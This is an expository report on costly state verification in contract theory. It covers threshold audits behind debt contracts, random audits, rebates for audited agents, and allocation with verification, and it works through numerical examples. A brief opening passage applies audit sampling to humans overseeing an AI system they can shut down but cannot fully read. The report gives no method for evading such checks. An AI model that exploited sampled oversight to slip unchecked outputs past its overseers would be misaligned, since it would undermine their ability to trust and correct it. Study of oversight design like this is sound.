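# Costly verification and random audits as complements to the right to terminate an agent

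## What a paid check adds to the right to dismiss an agent

Contract theory studies how people with conflicting interests can work together when one of them knows things the other does not. Much of it concerns delegation, where someone hands over a task, keeps the right to end the arrangement, and has to judge how the task is going from what the other party chooses to report. Paying for audits lets the person who delegated the task check whether reports are true and punish any lies the audits uncover. They can audit every suspicious report or a random share of all reports. Economists call models of this kind costly state verification, after Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), in which only one party sees the outcome unless someone pays for an audit.

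A newer application is to people who can switch off an AI system but cannot read all its output. *The Oversight Game* (2025) formalises an extreme case in which the human can correct the system only by shutting it down, and every consultation places some burden on the human. The practical question is how far checking a sample of the outputs can replace reading them all.

A principal delegates a task, and an agent carries it out and reports on it. Examples of principal and agent are an insurer and a policyholder who files a claim, an investor and the firm that spends the investor's money, and an editor and a freelance contractor. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, add doctors, lawyers and managers, as well as less obvious pairs such as a government and its taxpayers. They point out that there would be little to study if principals could get agents to adopt their objectives at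 no cost. The usual obstacle is private information, which is knowledge relevant to the deal that only the agent has. A driver knows whether she was looking at the road when she crashed, but her insurer does not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Popular information* (2016), written for the economics prize that Hart and Holmstrom shared, uses vehicle insurance to explain the consequence. An insurer that could see every careless act could cover true accidents in full and refuse claims for reckless ones. Since it cannot, it leaves part of the loss with the driver.

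A report is whatever the agent tells the principal about the matter, such as a claim form, a set of accounts, or a contractor's note that she has checked every quotation in a manuscript. Some reports describe what the agent did, and others describe what the agent found. Hart and Holmstrom distinguish these as hidden action and hidden information, but the agent can report falsely in both cases.

An audit is a check that costs the principal an amount *c* and may reveal whether the agent's report was true, as when an insurer sends an adjuster to look at the car. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adopts Jensen and Meckling's 1976 accounting, which divides the cost of delegating into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and a residual loss, which is the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from the ones the principal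 would have made. Audits are a monitoring expense, worth paying for only while they reduce the residual loss by more than they cost.

The penalty, *F*, is what a caught agent loses beyond the gain from the lie. If an insurer catches a claimant padding a repair bill, she loses the padding; if the insurer also cancels her policy, the cancellation is the penalty. Limited liability, *L*, is the most that anyone can make the agent lose, so *F* cannot exceed it. An investor cannot recover more from a bankrupt firm than the firm owns. The termination right is the principal's power to end the relationship, which an editor exercises by sending a contractor no more work. How much the contractor loses depends on her continuation value, which is what she expects to gain from staying.

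These pieces meet in the incentive constraint. Hart and Holmstrom write the general version as an inequality: the agent's expected utility from the action the principal wants, after subtracting the cost of that action, must be at least as high as from any other action open to the agent. For reports this becomes

expected payoff from a true report ≥ expected payoff from any false one.

An insurer satisfies the constraint when padding a claim brings the claimant, on average, no more than filing an honest one.

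Public benefits programs have nearly all of these elements. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models applicants who report their assets to an agency. The agency cannot afford to verify every claim, so it audits a fraction of them. Applicants anticipate the audit policy when they decide whether to misreport.

### An agent with numbers

Suppose a contractor's fee includes 10 for checking quotations. If she has left some unchecked, she can admit it and forgo the 10, or falsely report that she checked them all and collect it. Her gain from an undetected false report is therefore *g* = 10. An audit by the editor exposes a false report with probability *d* = 0.8, in which case she must return the 10 and loses a further *F*.

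| Symbol | Meaning | Value for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | what the agent gets from a false report that goes uncaught | 10 |
| *d* | detection rate: the chance that an audit exposes a false report | 0.8 |
| *a* | false-alarm rate: the chance that an audit condemns a true report | open |
| *p* | audit probability: the chance that the principal audits a given report | the principal's choice |
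| *c* | cost of one audit to the principal | open |
| *F* | penalty | open, at most *L* |
| *L* | limited liability: the most the agent can lose | open |

Any unit works as long as *g*, *c*, *F* and *L* share it. Townsend's model is simpler in that an audit reveals the truth without error, so *d* is 1. How often the editor has to audit depends mainly on how much a contractor would lose if caught.

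### Why the right to dismiss does little by itself

Suppose for now that the editor can dismiss the contractor but cannot audit her. Future commissions are worth 1,000 to the contractor, a hundred times what she could gain from one false note, so the threat of dismissal seems enough to deter her from writing one.

The right to dismiss does not by itself deter a contractor from lying, because the editor can base dismissal only on what she sees, and she sees only the note. Suppose she dismisses the sender of a clean note with probability *q*. A contractor who sends a clean note expects 10 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000, whether or not the contractor checked the quotations. Raising the continuation value from 1,000 to a million changes both expected payoffs equally, because lying does not make dismissal more likely.

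If the editor never dismisses anyone over a clean note, a contractor with unchecked quotations gets 1,010 for lying and 1,000 for owning up. If the editor instead dismisses contractors for the poor work they own up to, the result is worse. A contractor who owns up then loses all her future commissions, so the advantage of the false note rises from 10 to 1,010.

The editor might instead dismiss contractors on general suspicion. Say she has 100 contractors who have all sent clean notes, and 20 of the notes are false. If she dismisses ten at random, on average she loses eight who told the truth and two who lied, and a fifth of the notes from the remaining 90 are still false. She has also had to pay to recruit replacements, and she has learned nothing about the contractors she kept.

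One dismissal rule does remove the temptation to lie. Under it, the editor dismisses one in every hundred contractors who send clean notes and none who admit a gap. The expected loss from sending a clean note is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which cancels the payment, so a contractor with unchecked quotations no longer gains by lying. But a contractor who did the checking bears the same expected loss and is no better off than if she had done none, so the rule also removes the reward for the work. Townsend's analysis shows more generally that without verification the agreed payment has to be constant, because it cannot depend on something that only the agent knows.

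All this assumes that the principal receives nothing but the agent's word. A termination right has more force when the principal also receives something harder to fake, such as money. A firm can misstate its revenue, but it cannot fake a payment into the investor's account. Povel and Raith (2004), in *Optimal debt with unobservable investments*, study an investor who observes neither what the entrepreneur invests nor what the project earns. The best contract in their model is a debt contract, and the entrepreneur repays without any audit because the threat of liquidation grows with the size of the default.

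A firm that truly earned too little to repay faces the same threat of liquidation as one that hid its earnings, because outsiders can't tell them apart. Poor performance is a similarly blunt trigger. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) shows that investors can ease the incentive problem with managers by committing to cut off funding when a firm does badly, but that this gives the firm's rivals a reason to make it do badly. A manager can then lose her funding because of something a competitor did. A termination right on its own is therefore weak, though not worthless, and it tends to be weakest where bad work stays hidden until long after the principal has paid for it.

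The editor still lacks a signal that differs between true and false reports. Holmstrom and Steven Shavell separately arrived at the informativeness principle in 1979. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it, an optimal contract ties payment to every outcome that can carry information about what the agent did. A note that both careful and careless contractors send carries no such information, but an audit result does. With *d* = 0.8, a false note fails the audit four times in five, while a true note fails only as often as the audit raises a false alarm. The editor can therefore base dismissal on the audit result.

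### What a check can do

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model a regulator that inspects a firm at a cost. Inspections give the firm incentives and also tell the regulator about the firm's quality, which the regulator values knowing for its own sake. It helps to split this informational role in two, because a principal can use an audit's findings either to repair the item inspected or to judge the agent who produced it. An audit can therefore correct the work, deter poor work, or teach the principal about the agent, and a policy that serves one of these functions well may serve another badly.

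Correction is the simplest of the three functions of an audit. If an adjuster finds that a repair bill is too high, the insurer pays the lower sum. Varas and colleagues mention safety inspections, where finding a hazard in time can prevent a disaster. Correction is the most dependable function because it works whether or not the agent knows about the audit or has anything to lose from it. It is also the most expensive to extend, because it benefits only the items the principal checks. An insurer that audits five claims in every hundred at random, with a detection rate of 0.8, corrects about 4 per cent of the false ones and pays the other 96 per cent.

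Audits can deter dishonesty even in claims that the insurer never checks. A claimant who knows that the insurer audits some claims, and that failing an audit would cost her more than she could gain by padding, has a reason to file honestly even though her own claim will probably not be audited. This works only if she has some idea of the audit policy, responds to expected losses, and has something to lose. If every claimant files honestly, the audits find nothing, and anyone who judges them only by the errors they correct will see no reason to keep them. The insurer must therefore be able to commit in advance to audits it may later prefer to skip.

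An audit also helps the principal learn about the agent. The editor in the earlier example has 100 contractors, 20 of whom sent false notes, and her audits are assumed never to condemn a true note. Before any audit, each contractor has a 20 per cent chance of being one of the 20. A failed audit makes this certain, while a passed audit lowers the chance to 0.04/0.84, or a little under 5 per cent. A clean note without an audit leaves it at 20 per cent. Of the audit's functions, this one bears most directly on the termination right, because the editor learns whom to dismiss and can avoid sending that person further work. The benefit depends on how consistently people behave, since one false note predicts the later conduct of a habitual liar much better than that of someone who had a bad week.

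The best timing for inspections depends on their purpose. Varas and colleagues find that a regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment, when incentives are the main concern, and at fixed intervals when information is. They cite restaurant hygiene as an example of the first case, because a kitchen could clean up for a visit it knew about, and aircraft as an example of the second, because they undergo one standard check every 400 to 600 flight hours. When both concerns matter, the best policy in their model gives a firm a fixed period without inspections after each one, followed by random inspections.

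Deterrence can also make it harder to learn about an agent from audits. A contractor who checks her quotations only because the editor might look will pass every audit, and so will one who would have checked them anyway. The editor's records then show how both contractors work when an audit is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how either would work if the editor stopped paying for audits.

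## Checking every suspicious report: the threshold rule

The simplest audit policy is deterministic. The principal and the agent agree in advance which reports the principal will audit, and the principal audits all of those and no others. Townsend analysed this policy to explain why ordinary contracts differ from those economic theory recommends. Theory implies that people with uncertain incomes should share risk through contracts whose payments vary with events, but a company's bond pays the same sum in a good year as in an excellent one, and many insurance policies leave small losses with the policyholder. He argued that finding out what happened costs money, so the parties write contracts that seldom require it.

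*Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (Gale and Hellwig, 1985) applies the idea to a business loan and also examines how much the borrower would invest. Attar and Campioni describe their model in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts* as a reformulation of Townsend's, and the two share most of their steps.

### What the contract fixes

An entrepreneur needs an investor's money for a project. When they sign the contract, neither knows what the project will produce, though both know the odds. Only the entrepreneur sees the output, and she reports a figure to the investor. If the contract requires an audit of that figure, he pays *c* and learns the true output. Otherwise he has only her report. She then pays him what she owes under the contract. The contract therefore specifies, before the project starts, which reports the investor will audit and how much the entrepreneur owes him for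 each level of output.

In Townsend's version, the entrepreneur requests the audit and bears its cost, much as a failing company files for bankruptcy. Townsend points out that this doesn't restrict the analysis, because she can pass the cost on through the other terms of the deal. This report assumes from here on that the investor pays.

### Why every unchecked report costs the same

Suppose the contract charges 30 for a reported output of 60 and 40 for a reported output of 80, and the investor checks neither report. An entrepreneur with 80 will report 60, pay 30 and keep the extra 10, so the investor never collects the 40. The same happens with any two unchecked reports that carry different payments. The investor can collect only the smallest payment among the unchecked reports, so he loses nothing by charging that amount, *D*, for all of them.

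An entrepreneur whose true report is checked cannot be made to pay more than *D* either. Suppose *D* is 40 and an entrepreneur with an output of 70 owes 50 after an audit. She can avoid the audit by making one of the unchecked reports and paying 40. An entrepreneur with an output below 40 can't pay more than 40 in any case.

This argument assumes only that the agent prefers more money to less and will lie to get it. It doesn't depend on probabilities or on the parties' attitudes to risk. It also shows how little an investor can lend without audits, because a fixed payment cannot exceed the worst possible output. In that case, a rational lender would make only loans that were profitable even after the worst outcome, as Crawford (1987) notes in *International Lending, Long-Term Credit Relationships, and Dynamic Contract Theory*. Audits let the parties set a repayment higher than the worst possible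 output.

### Why the investor checks the low reports

In the basic version of Gale and Hellwig's model, both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoffs. The investor funds the project if his average receipts, after he has paid for audits, reach the amount he requires. The entrepreneur keeps the rest:

entrepreneur's average payoff = average output − investor's required return − expected audit costs

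For a given project, a contract can change only the last term. The best contract for the entrepreneur is therefore the one with the lowest expected audit costs.

Goldstein proves in *Financial Contracting* that under this contract the investor audits only reports below a threshold. For any contract that gives the entrepreneur a reason to tell the truth, let *D* be the payment for unchecked reports. An entrepreneur with less than *D* cannot pay it, so the investor must audit all outputs below *D* and may also audit some above it.

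The parties can replace this contract with one that keeps the same *D*, has the investor audit only outputs below *D*, and lets him take everything when he audits. He then audits no more often than before and collects at least as much at every output, because he gets *D* when output is above *D*, which is the most he could have got before, and the whole output when it is below *D*. If this brings him more than he requires, the parties can lower *D* until he receives exactly the required amount. Fewer outputs then fall short of *D*, which reduces audits further, and the entrepreneur keeps the saving.

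Gale and Hellwig call the result a standard debt contract. The borrower owes a fixed repayment. If her output falls short of it, she goes bankrupt and hands over everything that remains after the cost of the audit, which represents the bankruptcy proceedings.

Townsend derived the same threshold rule for an entrepreneur who dislikes risk. One of his proofs starts with a contract under which the investor audits scattered levels of output, then moves all the audits to the bottom of the range while keeping their total probability the same. The audits cost no more, but the entrepreneur now gets relief from the full repayment when she is poorest, which is when she values it most. In an insurance policy, the threshold is the deductible, the amount of any loss that the policyholder bears herself. She files a claim only if her loss exceeds it.

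### An output of 100 or 20

Suppose the project produces either 100 or 20 with equal probability, so output averages 60. The investor needs 50 back on average, and an audit costs 10. He could audit reports of 100, reports of 20, both, or neither.

| Reports the investor audits | Expected audit cost | Most he can collect on average, after audit costs | What the entrepreneur keeps if he gets 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
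| None | 0 | 20 | No funding |
| High only | 0, because no one would report high output | 20 | No funding |
| Low only | 5 | 55 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 50 | 0 |

If he audits only low reports, he collects 20 after a low output and spends 10 of it on the audit. The repayment after a high output, *R*, must make up the difference:

0.5 × *R* + 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 50, so *R* = 90

The entrepreneur keeps 10 after a high output and nothing after a low one, or 5 on average. The average output of 60 is split into 50 for the investor, 5 for audits and 5 for her. She has no reason to lie. If she has 100 and reports 20, the audit exposes the lie and the investor can take all 100, so she loses the 10 she would have kept by reporting truthfully.

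If audits cost 20 instead of 10, the repayment would have to be 100 and she would keep nothing. If they cost more than 20, the investor would refuse to fund the project, even though it produces 60 on average and he needs only 50. Gale and Hellwig found a milder form of this loss when the parties can choose the size of the investment. If there is any chance of a costly bankruptcy, they invest less than they would if the investor could see the output for free. Crawford explains that investing slightly less than the ideal amount loses almost no output but noticeably reduces the chance of bankruptcy.

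It is easier to see why the investor should take everything from an entrepreneur who has done badly when there are three possible outputs rather than two. Suppose the output is 20, 60 or 100 with equal chance, and the investor needs 40 on average after audit costs. If he takes the whole 20 after the worst outcome, he needs a repayment of 55 after each of the other two. Audits then cost 3.33 on average, and the entrepreneur keeps an average of 16.67.

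Now suppose he lets her keep 15 of the 20. He would then need 62.50 after each of the other outcomes, which she cannot pay when output is 60. He therefore has to audit reports of 60 as well, and the repayment after an output of 100 rises to 75. Leniency after the worst outcome thus doubles expected audit costs to 6.67, which lowers her average payoff to 13.33.

### What makes a report suspicious

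In these models, a report is suspicious if an agent could gain by making it falsely when no one checks. More exactly, a report *m* is suspicious under a given contract if, after some other outcome *y*, the agent would do better by reporting *m* unchecked than by truthfully reporting *y*.

A report is suspicious if an entrepreneur could gain by making it falsely, however probable the report is. In the example, a report of 20 is unsurprising because half of all projects produce 20. It is still suspicious, because an entrepreneur with 100 would keep 80 by reporting 20 unchecked, compared with 10 if she told the truth. Her gain from misreporting, *g*, would be 70. If the project also had a one-in-a-million chance of producing 10,000, the investor would have no reason to check a report of 10,000, however hard it was to believe. That report requires the same fixed repayment as a report of 100,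 so no one gains by making it falsely. An investor who spent his audit budget on surprising reports would check this one and miss false reports of 20.

A report is suspicious if someone would gain by making it falsely. An insurance claim is suspicious in this sense because a driver with an undamaged car would gain by filing one. Honest claims are suspicious too, since the insurer cannot tell them from false ones until it checks. A driver who files nothing gives her insurer no such reason to inspect her car.

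A report of low profits is suspicious when the firm owes its investors more after a good year, because a firm that did well would gain by reporting low profits. But if the investors pay the manager a bonus that rises with profits, she gains by overstating them, and the investors should audit high reports instead. Which reports are suspicious therefore depends on how the payments vary with the report. The editor in the quotation-checking example pays the contractor 10 for a clean note, so the clean note is the suspicious one.

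Whether to check a report of failure depends on how the principal pays. Suppose the editor asks the contractor to find the source of a quotation, and she replies that she could not find it. If the editor pays by the hour, a contractor who barely looked gains by sending this reply, so the editor should check it. If the editor pays only for sources found, the same reply costs the contractor her fee, so the editor should instead check reports that name a source.

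A flat fee for either answer is harder to deal with, because a contractor who never searched can collect it by reporting failure or by inventing a source. Neither report is safe to leave unchecked. Townsend's model does not cover this case, since output in that model does not depend on the entrepreneur's effort.

### What the result depends on

The threshold rule assumes, among other things, that an audit always reveals the truth. Suppose the detection rate is 0.8 instead of 1. An entrepreneur who has 100 and reports 20 now keeps 80 whenever the audit misses the lie, so lying earns her 16 on average. Telling the truth leaves her only 10, so she lies. The investor could raise her payoff from honesty to 16 by lowering the repayment to 84, but he would then receive 47 on average, and he needs 50. If the entrepreneur can lose no more than the project's output, the contract works only with a detection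 rate of at least 0.875. Goldstein notes that the rule also assumes the entrepreneur can't take the hidden money before the auditor arrives. If she could spend it first, a perfect audit would expose the lie but recover nothing.

Audits can also condemn true reports, and this risk favours the threshold rule. Duncan and Nolan (2019), in *Disputes, debt, and equity*, study a risk-averse entrepreneur and an investor who can audit at random. Auditing less often saves money but requires larger penalties to deter lying. When audits make mistakes, some of those penalties fall on honest entrepreneurs who have just had a bad year. Duncan and Nolan show that if audits are cheap enough, the best contract keeps penalties small and has the investor audit every sufficiently low report. In their model, the risk of error leads to the non-random audits that Townsend had assumed.

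The threshold rule also assumes that the investor audits every low report, rather than a random selection, and that he keeps his promise to audit. Townsend himself found that auditing low reports with a probability below one can do better. Keeping the promise costs the investor money once the report is in, since under this contract everyone who reports 20 is telling the truth. Without that commitment, he would accept any offer above 10 to skip the audit, and an entrepreneur with 100 could also report 20 and make him the same offer.

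Risk neutrality matters less than these. If the entrepreneur dislikes risk, the investor still audits only low reports, but he should no longer take everything. In the 100-or-20 example, he could collect 95 after a high output and 15 after a low one. He would still receive 50 on average after paying an average of 5 for audits. The entrepreneur would keep 5 either way, instead of 10 or nothing, which a cautious person would prefer. Attar and Campioni report that Gale and Hellwig found similarly that a bankrupt borrower who dislikes risk keeps a fixed positive amount as a form of insurance.

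The models also cover a single period. Over a longer relationship, as Crawford notes, a lender can judge whether a whole history of reports is plausible. The investor can't judge honesty from one report of 20, but if each year's output were independent of the last, an output of 20 ten years in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times. Ten such reports in a row are therefore evidence of dishonesty.

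A longer relationship also relaxes the rule that the entrepreneur pays the same amount after every unaudited report. Attar and Campioni describe a two-period model by Chang in which the investor still audits first-period reports only if they fall below a critical level. When the investor does not audit, the entrepreneur can pay more in the first period and less in the second, because only the total has to be constant.

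Finally, the parties know equally little when they sign. Attar and Campioni also discuss a model by Choe in which the entrepreneur learns in advance whether her project is good. The contract is still a debt contract, but it has to guarantee her some payment for turning down a bad project, because otherwise she would always recommend going ahead.

### Whether ordinary debt proves the theory

Much real lending looks like the contract in these models. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender asks few questions while she pays but investigates if she stops. This resemblance doesn't prove the theory right. Lacker, in *Why Is There Debt?*, objects that the model yields debt only under an "ad hoc restriction" to audits that either always happen or never do. He adds that one can't defend the restriction by calling random audits unrealistic, because many financial arrangements include them.

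Several rival theories also predict debt. In Lacker's model, the borrower can hide part of her harvest and the lender cannot audit her. If she pays less than she owes, she must also hand over collateral, such as tools or furniture. The contract sets the amount so that she never gains by pretending to be poorer than she is. If she cares only about average payoffs, and she owes 90 but pays 20, she gives up goods that are worth 70 to her. The goods may be worth much less to the lender, since their main purpose is to keep the borrower honest. Povel and Raith's model also has no audits, and the entrepreneur repays her debt because she fears liquidation. A debt contract alone therefore does not show whether audits, collateral or the threat of liquidation makes the borrower repay.

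The theory also leaves some features of debt unexplained. It explains why repayments do not depend on facts that only the borrower knows, but not why they often do not depend on public facts either. Lacker asks why so few loans adjust for inflation, when official price statistics are widely available and the borrower cannot falsify them. Townsend acknowledged that his model could not explain why companies have both debt and publicly held shares. He wrote that the paper "cannot be termed a success" as an account of how firms finance themselves.

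Duncan and Nolan offer better evidence than the existence of debt. Their model predicts how interest rates, the chance of default and the amount borrowed relative to the owner's wealth should move together, and the predictions broadly match estimates for firms in the United States. These predictions could more easily have been wrong than a prediction only that debt exists. But the match supports a model in which audits are sometimes wrong, whereas audits in Townsend's model are always accurate.

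## Checking some reports at random

An investor who audits every report of 20 audits more often than he needs to in order to deter lying. In the example with an output of 100 or 20, an entrepreneur who has 100 keeps 10 if she tells the truth and nothing if she reports 20, because the audit always exposes the lie. If the investor skipped a few audits, she would still do better by telling the truth, and he would save 10 on each audit he skipped.

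Townsend used this slack to improve on his own threshold rule. He also considered a project with two possible outputs, starting from a contract under which low reports are always audited and a caught liar ends up with nothing. He then lowered the probability of an audit after a low report to slightly below one. Lying became a little more attractive but still paid less than honesty, the investor received as much as before, and the parties spent less on audits. The investor commits to the audit probability, and a random device whose odds both parties know, such as an urn, determines whether an audit takes place.

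### How few audits are enough

Suppose the investor audits a report of 20 with probability *p* and never audits a report of 100. He takes the whole 20 from anyone who truthfully reports it, and he takes everything from anyone he catches lying. An entrepreneur with 100 keeps 100 − *R* if she tells the truth, where *R* is the repayment after a high output. If she reports 20, she keeps 80 when no audit follows and nothing when one does. She tells the truth if

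100 − *R* ≥ (1 − *p*) × 80

The investor still needs 50 on average after paying for audits:

0.5 × *R* + 0.5 × (20 − 10*p*) = 50, so *R* = 80 + 10*p*

Putting the second line into the first gives 20 − 10*p* ≥ 80 − 80*p*, so *p* must be at least 60/70, or 0.857. The repayment is then 88.57. Audits cost 4.29 on average instead of 5, and the entrepreneur keeps the difference.

This modest saving grows if the investor needs only 30, perhaps because the entrepreneur has put some of her own money into the project. The repayment is then 40 + 10*p*, and the lowest workable *p* is 20/70, or 0.286.

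| What the investor needs | Share of low reports he audits | Repayment after 100 | Expected audit cost | What an honest entrepreneur with 100 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 85.7% | 88.57 | 4.29 | 11.43 |
| 30 | All | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 30 | 28.6% | 42.86 | 1.43 | 57.14 |

The smaller loan needs a third as many audits because the entrepreneur has more to lose by lying and less to gain. If the investor catches her, she forfeits what she would have earned by telling the truth, which is 57.14 with the smaller loan and 11.43 with the larger one. An undetected lie saves her 22.86 with the smaller loan and 68.57 with the larger one.

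At the other extreme, suppose the investor needs 55. The repayment rises to 100, so an honest entrepreneur keeps nothing. Then *p* has to be 1, because someone who earns nothing by telling the truth will lie if there is any chance of escaping the audit. Random audits therefore make some loans cheaper in this example, but they do not lead the investor to fund a project that the investor would refuse if audits were certain.

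### Why the audits cannot dwindle to nothing

If a larger loss allows fewer audits, the principal might make the loss enormous and almost never audit. Townsend noted that this would work if there were no limit to how severe a penalty could be. The parties could then set the audit probability as close to zero as they liked, but not at zero, because then nothing would deter a lie. There would be no best contract, since the parties could always save a little more by auditing less.

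Limited liability rules out enormous penalties, but a principal might still try to motivate honesty by promising a fortune to any agent who passes a very rare audit. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png suggested in 1989 that when the agent is risk neutral, random audits could bring the parties as close as they liked to the outcome they would get if the principal could see everything for free. The cost of verification would then hardly matter, and some economists took this as a reason to study only non-random audits.

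Snyder (1999), in *Bounding the benefits of stochastic auditing*, proves that the suggestion is wrong. His argument starts from any low report *m*, which an entrepreneur with any output *x* could choose to make. If no audit follows, she pays at most *m*, because the contract cannot demand more than the output she reported. If an audit follows, she loses *x*. Lying therefore costs her at most *p* × *x* + *m* on average, and she will not pay more than that for telling the truth. Averaging over all possible outputs gives a limit on what the investor can collect, and it follows that

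*p* ≥ (what the investor needs − *m*) / average output

In the 100-or-20 example, the formula gives a minimum audit rate for low reports of 0.5 if the investor needs 50 and about 0.167 if he needs 30. The true minimums are 0.857 and 0.286, so the formula understates how many audits he needs, but it still shows that the cost of verification never becomes trivial. If output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the investor needs 40 and an audit costs 10, Snyder's bound puts expected audit costs at 1.6 or more, compared with a surplus of only 10 if information were free.

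### Paying honest agents more when an audit clears them

Moderate rewards can reduce the number of audits a principal needs, but large ones cannot replace audits. For example, in the project with three equally likely outputs of 20, 60 and 100, the investor needs 40 on average and each audit costs 10. If he audits every report of 20, he spends an average of 3.33 on audits. If he audits 85.7 per cent of those reports and charges 54.29 after either of the higher outputs, he spends 2.86.

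He can do better still by charging different amounts after 60 and 100, which means auditing some reports of 60 as well. The cheapest contract that never leaves him paying the entrepreneur a net sum works like this:

| Report | Audit probability | Payment without an audit | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56.6% | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 22.6% | 55.12 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 65.28 | No audit |

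Audits now cost 2.64 on average. Oddly, an entrepreneur who truthfully reports 60 normally pays 55.12 but pays nothing if the investor audits her.

The rebate works because a liar never receives it. An honest entrepreneur with 60 pays 42.64 on average, and without the rebate, an entrepreneur who falsely reported 60 and escaped an audit would pay the same amount. With the rebate, the investor can charge 55.12 for an unaudited report of 60 without taking more from honest entrepreneurs on average, so an entrepreneur with 100 has less reason to report 60. The investor cannot raise the unaudited payment for reports of 20 in the same way, because an entrepreneur with 20 already pays all she has.

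Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, establish the general result for a principal who wants to extract money from an agent of unknown wealth. Both are risk neutral, and the principal may use only monetary incentives and may never make a net payment to the agent. The efficient schemes generally involve random audits and rebates after an audit. The ban on net payments matters in their theory. Snyder recounts their numerical example in which, without such a limit, the principal can get ever closer to a maximum revenue that no workable contract attains.

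Mookherjee and Png reached similar conclusions about randomness and rewards for taxpayers and policyholders who dislike risk. A reward that depends on a random audit is a gamble, but a small gamble does a cautious person very little harm. Suppose an insurer audits one claim in five, pays an extra 4 on claims that pass, and pays 1 less on claims it does not audit. An honest claimant receives the same amount on average. A fraudulent claimant receives 1 less if he escapes an audit, and never collects the extra 4. Halving these sums also halves the deterrent effect, but it reduces the harm from risk to an honest claimant by roughly three quarters. Some reward is therefore worth offering when the insurer has room to offer it, though a large one may not be.

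Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, work out what such a policy looks like. They first assume that a policyholder's dislike of a given gamble does not change with her wealth. The insurer then pays nothing for damage below a threshold. Above it, the insurer fully covers each additional unit of damage if it has verified the claim. If it has not, it subtracts a further deductible, which vanishes as the damage becomes very large. If policyholders instead mind a given gamble less as they grow richer, it may be best to pay something on small claims, and the payment need not rise steadily with the damage.

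The reward also depends on the insurer's ability to commit to its audits. *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?*, a 1998 thesis, finds that without this commitment the best policy pays the same amount whether or not the insurer checks the claim. Duncan and Nolan's model of mistaken audits also showed that the case for random audits does not hold under some kinds of error.

### Which reports deserve more audits

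In the three-output contract, the investor audits reports of 20 more often than reports of 60, and never audits reports of 100 because no entrepreneur is tempted to make that report falsely. Entrepreneurs with 60 and those with 100 are both tempted to report 20, which would save them more than any other false report.

Townsend guessed that the audit probability should never rise with output and might be zero at the highest output, but he could not prove it. Border and Sobel prove, under their assumptions, that as the agent's wealth rises, payments before an audit rise and audit probabilities fall. The case for random audits and rewards does not settle how audit rates should vary with income, so Mookherjee and Png had to investigate that separately for people who dislike risk.

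Random audits work better when the principal looks at the reports before choosing which to check. According to *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article about the university's tax research, the economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde found that a tax authority raises more revenue at less cost by auditing everyone who reports an income below a cutoff than by auditing a random selection of all returns. Random selection from all returns spends money on checking reports that no one would gain by faking. Border and Sobel's scheme improves on both policies because it uses the reports to set the probability of an audit and then selects individual returns at random.

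The odds need not fall gradually. In *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), the penalty is proportional to the tax a firm evades, so the firm's expected gain from understating its profit is

(1 − π × audit probability) × tax avoided

where π measures how heavily an audit penalises each unit of evaded tax. If π is 2, an audit probability of one half removes the gain from any understatement, large or small. A firm tempted to hide a great deal therefore needs no higher audit probability than one tempted to hide a little. The audit probability still must not rise with reported profit. But if the return to extending audits grows with profit, the authority does best to cover either all the reports in a class of firms or none of them. The classes reflect the data it already holds about each firm.

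The order reverses when agents gain by overstating, as applicants for a subsidy do.

### When the principal cannot use money

A funding agency with one grant to award can't sensibly ask researchers to pay for it and usually can't fine those who exaggerate, so it can only refuse them the grant. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study this problem in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*. In their model, each applicant wants the prize and knows how much the principal would gain by giving it to her. The principal can check any claim at a cost, and a check always reveals the truth.

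The best procedure names one applicant as the favourite and sets a threshold. Suppose that a check costs 10, the threshold is 50 and laboratory A is the favourite. The agency subtracts the cost of a check from each reported value. If B reports 55 and C reports 40, their net values of 45 and 30 fall below the threshold, and A receives the grant without a check. If B reports 70, the highest of the three reports, its net value of 60 exceeds the threshold, so the agency checks B and awards it the grant if the claim is true.

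Once the agency has the reports, it does not need to randomize. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that every optimal procedure is essentially either of this kind or a lottery over several equally good procedures of this kind. The reason is the same as for the entrepreneur who owes all 100. A weak applicant who is not the favourite expects nothing from an honest report. She would exaggerate if she had any chance of winning with an unchecked exaggeration, so the agency has to check every winning claim from such applicants. The favourite has something to lose, because she receives the grant by default when the others report low values. The agency benefits from favouring an applicant who is expensive to check, because it then avoids checking her in those cases.

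Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, change the timing and weaken the penalty. The principal learns the winner's true value for free after awarding the prize, but can then destroy only part of the prize's value to the winner. For example, a college might withdraw the rest of a scholarship after the student has spent a year on it. If the penalty removes 60 per cent of the value, a false claim still brings the applicant 40 per cent. Applicants will therefore be honest only if the weakest has at least 40 per cent of the strongest applicant's chance of winning.

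This prevents the college from always choosing the best candidate. With few applicants, it should choose the highest claim but limit how high or low a claim can be, so that it treats the strongest candidates alike and the weakest candidates alike. With many applicants, it should shortlist everyone above a bar and a random fraction of those below it, then draw the winner by lot from the shortlist. Beyond a certain number, more applicants don't benefit the college. The 60 per cent can also stand for a 60 per cent chance of discovering a false claim and taking back the whole prize. Auditing fewer winners then saves money, but it means the college must give weak applicants a better chance of winning.

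Randomness plays a different role when the good is divisible and auditors are few. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) consider a principal who has *n* agents and can audit at most *k* < *n* of them. Audits cost nothing up to that limit and always reveal the truth. For example, a regulator might hand out free carbon permits to firms that each want as many as they can get, when only the firm itself knows how many it should have.

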